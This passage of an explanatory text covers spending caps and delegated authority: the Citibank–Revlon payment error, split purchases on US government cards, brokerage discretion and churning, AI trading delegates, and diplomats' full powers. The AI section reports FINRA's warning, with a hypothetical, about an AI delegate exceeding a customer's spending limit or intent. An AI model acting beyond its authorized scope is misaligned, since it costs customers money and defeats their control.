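When the bias is small, the cap helps only modestly. In the first row, it reduces the loss by about 13% compared with free choice, while taking away her discretion makes the loss more than eight times as large as under free choice. With a bias of 0.3, free choice is slightly worse than no discretion, but a cap is clearly better than either. Once the bias reaches 0.5, she would hit the cap every time, so the company may as well fix the amount itself.

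The calculation compares different caps, but the company could instead permit a set of amounts with gaps, such as $20,000 or $70,000 but nothing in between. Holmström showed that a continuous range is best in this setting, and Alonso and Matouschek find that the same holds more generally when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

The company also has to keep its word. If she asks for the full $90,000, the company learns that the right amount is probably high and may be tempted to change her decision. If it often does, she will choose her requests with that in mind, and the company will learn less from them. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational Delegation*, study a principal who cannot make binding promises but deals with a series of agents over time. They find that when biases are small, letting agents decide up to a threshold is best for almost any distribution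 of θ.

The model leaves out several things that matter in an actual company. It has no escalation, so a manager who needs $95,000 cannot get it. A company whose managers can ask for more can set a lower cap, but its directors must spend time on the requests. The manager in the model also knows the right amount without investigating, whereas a real one might investigate less carefully if someone else will make the decision. There is no supplier who might enforce a contract above the cap, and there is only one purchase, so she cannot split it to stay under the cap. Most importantly, she never makes a mistake. She chooses badly only because she wants something different from what the company wants, so a second signature could only catch choices made for that reason.

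### Citibank's $900 million mistake

Citibank administered a loan that Revlon, a cosmetics company, had taken out in 2016, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan, which was not due until 2023. The people who approved the payment had no known conflict of interest.

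Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case in New York, described the approvals in his February 2021 opinion. Citibank required three people to review such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor there checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval.

To pay the interest using the bank's software, the staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then divert the principal to an internal Citibank account so that it never left the bank. Diverting it required setting three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal". The first contractor set only "principal", and the second contractor and the manager also believed this was enough. The software displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but did not show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the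 bank, the warning gave them little reason to stop.

The three people who approved the payment shared the same misunderstanding of the software, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing. If each had missed one error in ten, independently of the others, only one error in a thousand would have got past all three. A reviewer who only compared the total leaving the bank with $7.8 million would have had a better chance of catching the error, even without understanding the fields. Citibank found the mistake the next day in a routine comparison of its accounts. One case can't show how often multi-person approval fails, since the errors that reviewers catch seldom reach a court.

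Some lenders returned the money, but ten investment managers kept about $500 million. They relied on a New York rule called *discharge for value*, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. Furman ruled for them. According to Torys' *Revlon erroneous payment decision reversed on appeal* (2022), he said that a mistake of this size had never happened before and would have seemed inconceivable.

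The federal appeals court reversed his decision on September 8, 2022, holding that a reasonably prudent person in the lenders' position would have made inquiries. Kelley Drye's *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known* reports that the court pointed to four red flags, including that Revlon had not given the notice the loan agreement required before an early repayment, that it appeared to be insolvent, and that its debt was trading far below face value. A single call to Citibank would have cleared the matter up. The court added that the rule did not apply anyway, because the lenders had no right to the principal yet. Judge Park (2022), in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020*, agreed with the result and began from the ordinary rule that people who receive money by mistake have to give it back.

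By December 16, 2022, Citibank had settled with all ten, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Both rulings applied the law of mistaken payments and did not depend on whether anyone had authority to approve the transfer. The loan market had already responded to Furman's ruling by then. Vinson & Elkins' *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders Does Not Invoke Discharge for Value Exception to Restitution* describes how "Revlon Blocker" clauses were added to standard loan agreements. These clauses are meant to ensure that an administering bank can recover a mistaken payment.

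## Government purchase cards and the evasion of spending limits

The US government gives many of its employees a payment card for small purchases. The main limit on these cards is a cap on each purchase, the *micro-purchase threshold*, which has been $15,000 for most purchases since October 2025. Up to that amount, a cardholder who considers the price reasonable can buy without seeking competing bids. A larger purchase normally needs competition and a *contracting officer*, an official with written authority to make bigger commitments for the government.

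Before purchase cards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019), even an order for office supplies required a written request to a contracting officer, who reviewed it, collected the signatures, placed the order and handled the paperwork. Now the cardholder buys directly, and a colleague called the *approving official* checks the purchase in advance or afterwards from the monthly statement and receipts.

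### From $2,500 to $15,000

Congress set the first threshold in 1994, at $2,500. The year before, a Clinton administration review had estimated that the government would save $180 million a year by making half of its small purchases by card. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the card program, has since put the savings at $1.7 billion a year. Both estimates come from supporters of the cards. GSA's figure measures savings in administrative costs, so it doesn't show whether cardholders pay more when they skip competitive bidding.

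The threshold rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $3,500 in 2015. The law requires the government to adjust such thresholds for inflation every five years, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2025-06* (2025), so these rises were meant only to preserve the original savings. In the defense act for fiscal year 2018, Congress nearly tripled the threshold to $10,000, sparing many larger orders the same paperwork, according to the Civilian Agency Acquisition Council's *CAAC Letter 2018-02* (2018). The rise to $15,000 was another inflation adjustment. The threshold has grown sixfold since 1994, while consumer prices have slightly more than doubled.

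Some construction work and services have lower thresholds. Agencies can also set lower limits for individual cardholders, and GSA's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025) advises them to consider each office's needs before allowing the maximum.

### Thirty-two bed cables

In March 2014, when the limit was $3,000 per purchase, a cardholder at a veterans' hospital in Dublin, Georgia, bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900. About 22 minutes later, the cardholder bought 16 more from the same vendor for about the same amount. Each order was under the limit, but the hospital had spent about $5,800 without competing bids. Dividing one purchase to stay under a limit is called a *split purchase*, and federal rules prohibit it.

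The cables appear in the *Review of Alleged Irregular Use of Purchase Cards by the Engineering Service* (2017) by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the hospital. The inspectors also found that a cardholder had rented copiers for about $5,600 in three orders within four minutes. In a sample of 130 purchases, 23 were splits and another 14 exceeded the lower, $2,500 limit for services. The inspectors estimated that about 100 of the engineering department's 5,100 card transactions broke the rules, accounting for 3.4% of the money spent.

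Approving officials should have noticed these purchases. One official oversaw 16 cardholders, although VA allowed only 10 without special permission, and those cardholders made 23 of the 37 improper purchases. VA later raised the limit to 25 card accounts, but many officials had more. In fiscal year 2019, cardholders under 154 of these officials made over 3.1 million transactions, or about 80 per official every working day. At that rate, an official has little time to notice that an order resembles one from 22 minutes earlier.

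A company often has to honor an order that exceeds an employee's private limit, because the employee has apparent authority. By contrast, an order beyond a federal cardholder's authority, called an *unauthorized commitment*, does not bind the government unless an official with enough authority later adopts it. The supplier therefore bears the risk of a limit it may not know about, although a supplier that has already charged the card has the money. By June 2017, the Dublin hospital had found 58 unauthorized commitments. Officials had adopted 26 of them and were still working on the rest.

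### What counts as one purchase

The micro-purchase threshold applies to the total amount of a purchase, much as the store chain in the previous section applied its caps to the whole maintenance contract. But someone has to decide which orders belong to the same purchase. VA's guidance, which the VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018) sets out, gives four examples of splits:

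- a cardholder buys several times from one vendor on the same day;
- a cardholder buys similar items from several vendors on the same day;
- a cardholder buys similar items over a longer period, from one vendor or several;
- several cardholders under one approving official buy similar items at about the same time.

Purchases are a split only if their total exceeds the limit and the buyer knew the full requirement at the time of the first purchase. Suppose a nurse buys $9,000 of dressings in the morning, and an unexpected rush of patients forces her to buy $9,000 more that afternoon. This is not a split, but it would be if she had known in the morning that the ward needed $18,000 of dressings, and the card records would look the same either way.

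Cardholders can also misunderstand the rule. In St. Louis, 12 cardholders made 178 split purchases, worth about $425,000 in total, from one building contractor. One paid about $2,500 to remove a window between two rooms and, on the same day, a similar amount to remove a window between two other rooms. The staff thought work in a different room or building was a separate purchase. According to a former chief of engineering, the accounting department had told them this at a training session years earlier. Inspectors found no sign that managers had asked anyone to evade the limit.

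The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, came to a different conclusion about two military housing repairs that a cardholder had paid the same merchant for on the same day. GAO did not treat them as a split purchase because they were for different housing units. The two decisions can be reconciled, since a hospital planning a renovation may know the total cost from the start, while two houses can develop faults independently, but a cardholder who had read only those decisions would still have trouble telling which purchases count as a split.

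### Suspected splits and proven ones

Some audits have found far larger numbers of possible splits. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2019 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2020) identified about 226,400, worth $564.7 million. The auditors searched VA's records for transactions with the same date, merchant and card number that together exceeded $10,000, but did not check whether any were actual splits.

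This method will flag some legitimate purchases. If six patients need $2,000 devices from the same manufacturer on the same day, the total is $12,000 and the method flags all six transactions, even if each patient's need arose separately. It also misses some real splits, such as a purchase divided into an $8,000 order on Monday and another on Tuesday.

The number of matches also depends heavily on the threshold. VA's count fell from about 834,000 in fiscal year 2017 to 701,000 in 2018 and 226,000 in 2019. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Annual Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Programs* (2019) shows that the matching threshold rose from $3,500 to $10,000 in June 2018, which probably explains much of the fall. Two $3,000 orders from one vendor on the same day would have counted in May 2018 but not in July.

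The VA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) used a slightly different matching rule and found 12,144 potential splits worth over $188 million. These potential splits contained more than 47,000 transactions, which is the fairer figure to compare with the earlier 226,400, because that figure counted individual transactions. The auditors rated the risk from splitting as low, again without examining the individual transactions.

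GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) estimated that 2% of the more than 17 million micro-purchases made across the government in fiscal year 2014 were improper, and found little evidence of fraud. Auditors drew a random sample of 300 purchases and asked agencies for the paperwork. The five improper purchases in the sample included a split purchase and a $2 charge approved by mistake.

The auditors also picked out 20 purchases that looked suspicious, including seven possible splits, but all 20 turned out to be proper. In one office, for example, the cardholders' names matched the merchants' names because the government was using card accounts to pay its housing inspectors. An order from a doughnut shop was for a Coast Guard vessel whose approved menu included doughnuts.

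GAO's result is consistent with the findings from Dublin and St. Louis, because a split purchase need not be fraudulent. A cardholder may split an order for things the hospital needs just to avoid paperwork. GAO's result also does not show that most suspected splits are innocent. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Potential Inappropriate Split Purchasing* found improper splits in 64 of 76 transactions at VA hospitals in New Jersey, where there had already been a criminal investigation. The Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025) examined 13 of 123 suspected cases in the Maryland county and confirmed all 13. These rates come from small samples, some of them from places already under suspicion, so we cannot infer from them how many of VA's 226,400 matches were violations.

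### What each kind of cap limits

A cap on each purchase limits total spending only if something also limits the number of purchases. With a $15,000 cap and no other limit, a cardholder could spend $14,000 every working day, which adds up to $280,000 in a 20-day month and $3.5 million in a 250-day year.

GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) describes a Department of Agriculture employee who used checks linked to her card account to make repeated payments to her live-in boyfriend, totaling more than $642,000 over six years. The department discovered this only when a whistleblower reported her. GAO estimated that 41% of card transactions across the government lacked proper authorization or evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods.

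A *cumulative cap* limits the total over a period. Suppose an office needs $42,000 of desks, and the cardholder tries to place three orders of $14,000 with one vendor on the same day. The table shows what happens if the office adds one more limit to the $15,000 cap.

| Additional limit | Effect on the three orders | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three go through | Any number of further orders |
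| $30,000 per calendar month | Two go through; the third must wait for the next month | Spending $30,000 on January 31 and another $30,000 on February 1 |
| $30,000 in any 30 days | Two go through; the third must wait until they drop out of the 30-day total | Splitting a purchase of up to $30,000 |
| $15,000 per vendor in any 30 days | Only the first goes through | Buying the desks from three vendors |

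The $30,000 calendar-month cap limits the cardholder to $360,000 a year. It also limits how much a dishonest cardholder can spend before anyone reviews the charges. If the approving official takes a month to review each statement, the cardholder could spend $60,000 before the first review is finished. A rolling 30-day window prevents the cardholder from spending two months' allowance on the last day of one month and the first day of the next.

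Neither cumulative cap would have stopped the purchase of the bed cables, since $5,800 is within $30,000. Matching orders by vendor would have caught it, because the two orders together exceeded the $3,000 threshold. A same-day window would have been enough, since the orders were 22 minutes apart, but the cardholder could have evaded it by placing the second order the next morning. A 30-day window would catch that too, but with today's $15,000 threshold it would also flag a hospital kitchen that spends $4,000 a week on fresh food from one supplier.

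Software can safely block a payment that would exceed a cumulative cap, because checking the total takes only arithmetic. Vendor matches are better sent to a person, who can ask what the cardholder knew and when.

### A $250,000 cap and a $1 cap

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government raised the cap on hurricane-related card purchases to $250,000, a hundred times the normal threshold. On October 3, about five weeks after the storm, the White House budget office withdrew the increase, and the limit returned to $2,500, or $15,000 for certain emergency operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Reverses $250,000 Micropurchase Cap* (2005) attributes the reversal to apparent concern about fraud and abuse.

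An executive order of February 26, 2025, required agencies to freeze employees' cards for 30 days, as far as the law allowed. The order was part of the cost-cutting campaign of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk. Many cards stayed open with a limit of $1. The order exempted disaster relief, law enforcement, the military and the border and immigration agencies, according to Ivanova (2025), in *Elon Musk's DOGE slapped a $1 limit on government credit cards*. Agency heads and DOGE staff could arrange further exceptions.

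GSA described the $1 limit as a "commonly used risk mitigation best practice" and said a new approval process would let purchases for critical work go ahead promptly. But a $1 cap leaves cardholders almost no discretion, so they must escalate nearly every purchase. Federal employees made about 18.5 million micro-purchases in fiscal year 2014, or roughly 1.5 million a month. If only a tenth of these had been urgent, officials would still have faced about 150,000 urgent requests a month.

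Employees soon reported problems. Ivanova writes that a worker at the Environmental Protection Agency could not buy the liquid nitrogen that keeps samples frozen, and said divisions were bartering for supplies. The Food and Drug Administration put an order for pipette tips on hold. Social Security staff could not print shipping labels, and Treasury lawyers temporarily lost access to federal court records.

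The limit affected the Army despite the military exemption. Ma (2025), in *DOGE's $1 card freeze hits research on lifesaving military gear*, reports that the freeze threatened about 100 purchases a week that Army researchers made for work on helmets, body armor and other protective gear. The Army also had to make an exception to pay genealogists who help identify the remains of soldiers. Many of these accounts come from unnamed employees, and they do not show how much the freeze cost or saved overall. A freeze saves money when it stops an unnecessary purchase, but it mostly adds a delay and another approval to necessary ones.

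The 30-day freeze ended on March 28 without an extension, but GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) told agencies to keep cutting the number of cards to the minimum they needed to function. From August, agencies had to report each month how many cards had limits above $1. GSA was still enforcing that guidance in October, when the general threshold rose to $15,000, and did not archive it until January 2026.

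### Whether approval saves money

GAO and the Department of the Interior disagreed over how much approval small purchases need. Interior let its cardholders make most micro-purchases without documented advance approval, partly because many of its staff fight wildfires or work in remote places. GAO wanted a record of each request but suggested that one approval could cover a range of purchases, such as a road crew's supplies for a year. Interior did not adopt the recommendation. A follow-up note to GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* records Interior's reply that the extra work would cost taxpayers more than it saved.

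A field experiment in Pakistan suggests that strict approval requirements can cost money. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, worked with the government of Punjab province and 600 of its procurement officers, who bought standard goods for public offices. Some officers got cash they could spend without prior approval from the officials who monitored their spending, and those officials could demand only documents on a fixed list. This autonomy lowered the prices the officers paid by 9% without reducing quality.

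The savings were larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The researchers also offered some officers performance pay, which had little effect where monitors caused such delays but more where they did not. Requiring a second signature protects the principal from a careless or dishonest buyer, but it also gives power to an approver who may have their own reasons to delay.

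Evidence from the Czech Republic points to the opposite danger. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a reform that let public officials choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts with an expected value below a threshold. After the reform, contracts clustered just below the threshold, which would not be expected if officials had ignored it when setting these values. An official could get a contract under the threshold by lowering the estimate or trimming the project, without splitting the contract.

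Clustering alone does not prove corruption, since an honest official might shrink a project slightly to avoid months of paperwork. But the researchers also found that firms with anonymous owners were more likely to win these contracts, which is harder to explain innocently. The results may differ from Punjab's partly because the officials were buying different things. Auditors can compare the price of printer paper across offices long after the purchase, whereas a building contract has few close equivalents. If so, a government can more safely give buyers freedom over standard goods than over construction.

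## Brokerage accounts: who chooses the trade

Most people who buy shares do so through a brokerage firm. They can decide every detail of a trade themselves or leave some of the decisions to an employee of the firm, the *broker*. Unlike a hospital employee with a purchase card, a broker may earn a commission on each trade, and so may have a reason to make more trades than the customer needs.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokerage firms, writes many of the rules on this subject. The federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

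### From approving every trade to full authorization

Suppose a retired teacher has $100,000 in a brokerage account. She can choose among five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who chooses what to trade | Who chooses the time and price | Who can withdraw money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every trade | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Time-and-price discretion | Customer | Broker | Customer |
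| Limited trading authorization | A person she names | The same person | Customer |
| Discretionary account | Broker | Broker | Customer |
| Full trading authorization | A person she names | The same person | Customer and that person |

If the customer approves every trade, the broker can recommend one but needs her agreement before placing it. A *limited trading authorization*, which customers often sign for a relative or an independent adviser, lets that person trade but not withdraw money, though some firms' forms let an adviser deduct fees. A *full trading authorization* also allows withdrawals, which makes it close to a power of attorney over the account.

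If the teacher's nephew can trade but not withdraw, he might lose her money on bad investments, but he can't simply transfer it to himself. The firm can enforce this limit because trades and withdrawals are separate operations. If she gives him her password instead, the firm's computers can't distinguish him from her, so in practice he has full authority. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns investors about trading services that ask for their login details.

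An investor who sells shares to a brokerage customer on an exchange never sees the forms that set out the broker's authority and doesn't need to, but the customer's firm does. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22* (2015) points out that firms must use reasonable diligence to understand the authority of each person who acts for a customer. If the broker buys shares without the customer's permission, the seller keeps the money, and her claim is against the broker and the firm. She should complain quickly, because if she sees the trade on her statement and waits to find out whether the price rises, the firm may argue that she approved it after the fact.

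### Two orders under Rule 3260

The teacher tells her broker, "Buy 100 shares of X when the price looks right." On another day she tells him, "Invest $10,000 in something suitable." Both orders leave him a choice, but FINRA's Rule 3260, *Discretionary Accounts*, treats them very differently.

The first order falls under an exception for time and price, which applies when the customer orders the purchase or sale of "a definite amount of a specified security". She has told the broker to buy 100 shares of X, so he needs no written authorization to choose when to buy and at what price. He must record on the order ticket that he used this discretion, which normally lapses at the end of the business day. If he holds off all day because X looks too expensive, he must ask her again the next day, unless she has signed and dated a specific instruction that gives him longer. Institutional customers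 can leave such orders open for longer.

With the second order she has chosen only the amount. The broker would decide what she owns, so Rule 3260 requires four things:

1. She must authorize a stated individual in writing before he trades. Her authorization does not cover his colleagues when he goes on holiday.
2. The firm must accept the account in writing, through a partner, officer or manager with that responsibility.
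3. The firm or that person must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing.
4. They must also review the account frequently for trading that is excessive in size or frequency.

The broker can avoid all this by calling her back. If he suggests 200 shares of a particular fund at about $50 and she agrees, she has made the choice herself.

Other orders are harder to classify. "Put $10,000 into X today" names the security, but the number of shares depends on the price (200 at $50, or 250 at $40). FINRA has proposed wording that would settle this by allowing "a definite dollar amount or quantity". "Buy up to 500 shares of X" probably falls outside the exception, because the broker would choose the amount.

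The third requirement, prompt approval by a manager, gives limited protection. Under Rule 3260, approval can come after the broker has placed the order, so the manager may discover an unsuitable purchase only when the customer already owns it. A manager who reviews orders one at a time may also miss that the broker is trading far too much, because each order can look acceptable on its own.

### Churning

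*Churning* is excessive trading that a broker carries out to earn commissions. A customer's discretionary authorization covers every purchase and sale, and each trade may look reasonable by itself. The broker breaches his duty of loyalty through the pattern of trades. FINRA Rule 3260 therefore prohibits trading that is excessive "in view of the financial resources and character" of the account.

Regulators commonly use two measures to detect it. Both use the account's average *equity*, which is the value of its investments and cash minus anything the customer has borrowed from the firm.

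- The *turnover rate* is the total cost of the securities bought during a period, divided by average equity and converted to a yearly rate.
- The *cost-to-equity ratio* is the total of commissions, fees and interest on borrowed money, divided by average equity and also converted to a yearly rate. It shows how much the investments must earn before the customer breaks even.

Suppose the teacher's account averages $100,000 in equity over six months. The broker makes 20 purchases and 20 sales of $20,000 each, charging a $300 commission per trade.

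Turnover rate = (20 × $20,000 ÷ $100,000) × 2 = 8

Cost-to-equity ratio = (40 × $300 ÷ $100,000) × 2 = 24%

The broker is replacing her whole portfolio about eight times a year, and her investments have to gain 24% a year just to cover his commissions. Yet a supervisor who looked at any one of the 40 orders would see a $20,000 trade with a 1.5% commission. A cap on each trade would not help much either, because it would not limit total trading, just as the micro-purchase threshold does not limit a cardholder's total spending.

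Regulators often treat a turnover rate above 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as a sign of excessive trading, though neither figure is a legal limit. Regulators also look at the customer's goals and finances, and at whether the broker kept selling securities soon after buying them.

The turnover rate and the cost-to-equity ratio can diverge. If the commission were $5 instead of $300, the turnover rate would still be 8, but the cost-to-equity ratio would fall to 0.4%. The trading might be unwise, but the broker would have little to gain from it. With a 4% commission on every purchase and sale, a turnover rate of only 3 would cost her 24% of her equity a year. The cost-to-equity ratio is therefore a better measure of harm from commissions than the turnover rate, which shows how actively the broker has traded.

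A broker can churn an account without written discretion. Some customers approve every trade their broker suggests, so the broker controls the account in practice. Since 2020, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of trades they recommend is not excessive, whether or not they control the account.

### FINRA's attempts to revise the rule

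FINRA inherited two sets of rules on discretionary accounts when it was formed in 2007. The rules from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) applied to all its member firms, while those from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) applied only to firms that also belonged to the exchange. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-63* (2009) proposed to merge them.

The merged rule would have required the customer to date the authorization and name a natural person. It would also have barred the person who chose the orders from approving them. FINRA also wanted to answer firms' questions about how long a spoken grant of time-and-price discretion lasts. If the teacher calls at 6 p.m., after the market has closed, discretion that ends with the business day is of little use to her broker. The proposal would have let him use it during the next normal trading session.

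FINRA received eight comment letters. Several commenters asked it to clarify the proposal, including whom and what it covered. The SEC had meanwhile changed its rules on how firms handle customers' uninvested cash, and those changes overlapped with parts of the proposal, so FINRA published a revised version in 2015.

The revised version would have let supervisors approve trades in bulk after the broker had made them, provided they did so promptly. It would also have exempted accounts that pay only a flat fee or a percentage of their assets from the approval requirements and the limits on excessive trading, because FINRA saw no danger of churning in them. That is reasonable, since extra trades earn the broker nothing, but a broker on a flat fee has an incentive to collect the fee and neglect the account.

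The most useful change for customers who wanted to set their own limits was probably a requirement that brokers use discretion only within the terms of the written authorization. If the teacher had written "no more than $5,000 in any one company", a broker who ignored that limit would have broken a FINRA rule as well as her instructions.

The 2015 version also covered people outside the firm. Before taking orders from the teacher's nephew, the firm would have needed her signed and dated authorization and his handwritten signature. It could then have accepted only orders within the authority she had given him. FINRA expected this to add little work because most firms already asked for some form of authorization.

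None of these changes is in Rule 3260, which FINRA last amended in 2019 and which keeps the older wording.

### AI delegates in customers' accounts

FINRA began to discuss AI delegates in detail in late 2025. Its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published that December, warns firms that such systems may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Suppose the teacher tells an AI delegate to put $5,000 into an energy fund. The delegate would exceed her limit if it spent $8,000. It could also put $5,000 into a fund that gains when energy prices fall, which would follow her words but almost certainly not her intention. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight, how to track what the systems do and how to restrict their actions.

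Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, returned to the subject in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post that Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates to January 27, 2026. He writes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A broker who has known the teacher for years would probably guess that she did not want to bet against energy prices. After talking to numerous firms, FINRA's staff listed systems that choose and execute trades among the types the industry was beginning to explore. FINRA described what could go wrong but did not report any trades that had exceeded a customer's authority. The post created no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

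Four months later, customers of Robinhood, a large brokerage, could have an AI delegate trade for them. When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI systems in May, it told customers that its support staff could compare their requests with what the system did. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its app that needs no technical setup. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential market at about 29 million customers and reported that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own AI systems.

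More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for AI delegates by late September, and the delegates were using Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day. This figure is not a count of trades, since Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for looking up a company and simulating an order as well as for placing one.

Robinhood limits these systems mainly through the account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer's own AI system can see all of their Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a dedicated one. If the teacher moves $2,000 into that account, the balance acts as a cumulative cap but does not restrict what the system buys. With Robinhood Agents, she can also limit the size of each trade.

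The customer must approve each trade that Robinhood Agents proposes unless she turns that setting off, which she can do at any time. Turning it off can give her something like a discretionary account. A human broker would need her written authorization and his firm's acceptance for the same change, and a supervisor would then have to approve his orders. Robinhood makes the customer responsible for monitoring the account, while warning that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Leaving approval on may not protect her much if the system proposes dozens of trades a day and she accepts them without reading them.

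Robinhood's sample instructions range from narrow to very broad. One is to buy $100 of a named stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. This fixes the stock and the amount of each purchase, but not the number of purchases. If that happens on 30 days, the system spends $3,000. Another is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves the system as much choice as "invest $10,000 in something suitable". Robinhood also announced "Loops", instructions that an AI delegate repeats around the clock until the customer turns them off, whereas a broker's time-and-price discretion normally ends the same day.

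An AI delegate earns no commission, so it lacks a broker's usual motive for churning. Costs can still take a large share of a small account. Robinhood offers data services for AI delegates at $5 to $30 a month. A customer with $1,500 in the account who takes the $30 service pays $360 a year, a cost-to-equity ratio of 24%, before any charge for the AI model.

It is unclear who is legally responsible when such a system trades badly. Robinhood classifies the account as "self-directed" and tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs. Rule 3260 restricts discretion that a firm or its brokers exercise, so on its face it does not cover an AI system a customer has chosen and connected. That reading seems weaker for Robinhood Agents, because Robinhood selects the models and runs the service. Roberts reports that the company does not consider this financial advice and compares it to customers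 asking the internet or a friend. But a friend who gives a stock tip cannot place the order. If the customer wanted the friend to trade for her, FINRA's 2015 proposal would have required both of them to sign.

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell expect years of litigation over whether the developer, the platform or the customer is liable for an AI delegate's trades (*Agents at the Gate*, LexBlog, 2026). They note that rules against market manipulation often depend on intent, which is hard to prove when no person chose the trade. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to the SEC in June with five colleagues. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside AI system reduces the broker's duties, when such a system or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required limits on funding, order size or positions.

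## Diplomats: full powers, instructions and provisional signature

A negotiator who signs treaties for a government usually works from two documents. *Full powers*, which the negotiator shows to the other side, name the negotiator and state what he or she may do for the government, such as negotiate a text, sign it or commit the state to it. *Instructions* set out what the government wants and what it will refuse, and they normally stay private. Unlike a supplier, who has to guess at a store manager's authority from his job, a foreign government can read a negotiator's authority in the full powers. But the most important limits are usually in the instructions.

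Suppose a government sends a fisheries official to negotiate with a neighboring country over how to divide a herring stock. Her full powers authorize her to negotiate and sign an agreement on herring. Her government has instructed her to accept no less than 40,000 tons a year, but she signs for 30,000. Whether she has committed her country depends on how she signed and what the neighbor knew about her instructions.

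### Who can act for a state

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers written treaties between states. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 7, a person represents a state if she produces appropriate full powers, or if the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that they meant to do without them. Some people need no full powers because of the office they hold:

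- heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, for every step in concluding a treaty;
- ambassadors and other heads of diplomatic missions, for settling the text of a treaty with the country where they serve;
- delegates to a conference or international organization, for settling a text there.

In the Convention, "adopting" a text means settling its wording, which is unrelated to adoption after the fact. An ambassador can agree to a treaty's entire wording and still need full powers to commit her country to it.

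*The Juridical Nature of Article 7 of the Vienna Convention* (Hutchinson, 1996) traces how the drafters came to this rule. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the proposals, first wrote it as advice to officials about which papers to carry. He later rewrote it from the point of view of the other government, which needs to know when it can safely rely on what an official does. Apparent authority addresses the same problem for the shop owner's supplier.

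Under Article 8, an act by someone who has no authority under Article 7 has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. If the herring official's full powers had covered only negotiation, her signature would have had no legal effect until her government confirmed it.

### Signing without committing

A signature does not always bind the state. Under Article 12, it does if the treaty provides for this, the negotiating states agreed to it, or the state showed that intention in the full powers or during the talks. Many important treaties also require ratification, so the government can examine the signed text before it commits itself.

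An official who doubts that her government will accept a text can sign it *ad referendum*, subject to her government's confirmation. If the government confirms, Article 12 treats this as a full signature. The herring official could have written those words beside her name and then telephoned the capital. The neighbor would have known that the question was open until her government accepted or refused the 30,000 tons. An official who signs this way escalates the decision to her government after the two sides have agreed on the wording.

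Confirmation supplies only the signature, so the government still has to ratify the treaty if ratification is required. Once a state has signed such a treaty, though, Article 18 requires it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. The official's country could decline to ratify the herring agreement, but it should not fish out the stock while deciding.

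### When a private limit counts

Now suppose that signature alone binds a state to the treaty, and that the official signs without qualification. Under Article 47, a state cannot use the fact that its representative ignored a specific restriction on her authority to escape a treaty, unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before she gave consent. Nobody told the neighbor about the 40,000 tons, so her country has to accept 30,000.

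Her government could have protected itself with a short note that morning, but the neighbor would then have known the smallest quota her government would accept and had little reason to offer more. Requiring ratification protects a government without revealing its limit, and negotiators can also use the requirement as leverage.

Some limits come from a country's own law, such as a constitution that requires parliament to approve any fishing treaty. Article 46, which Hutchinson reprints, lets a state rely on such a rule only if the rule was of fundamental importance and its violation was "manifest". A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice.

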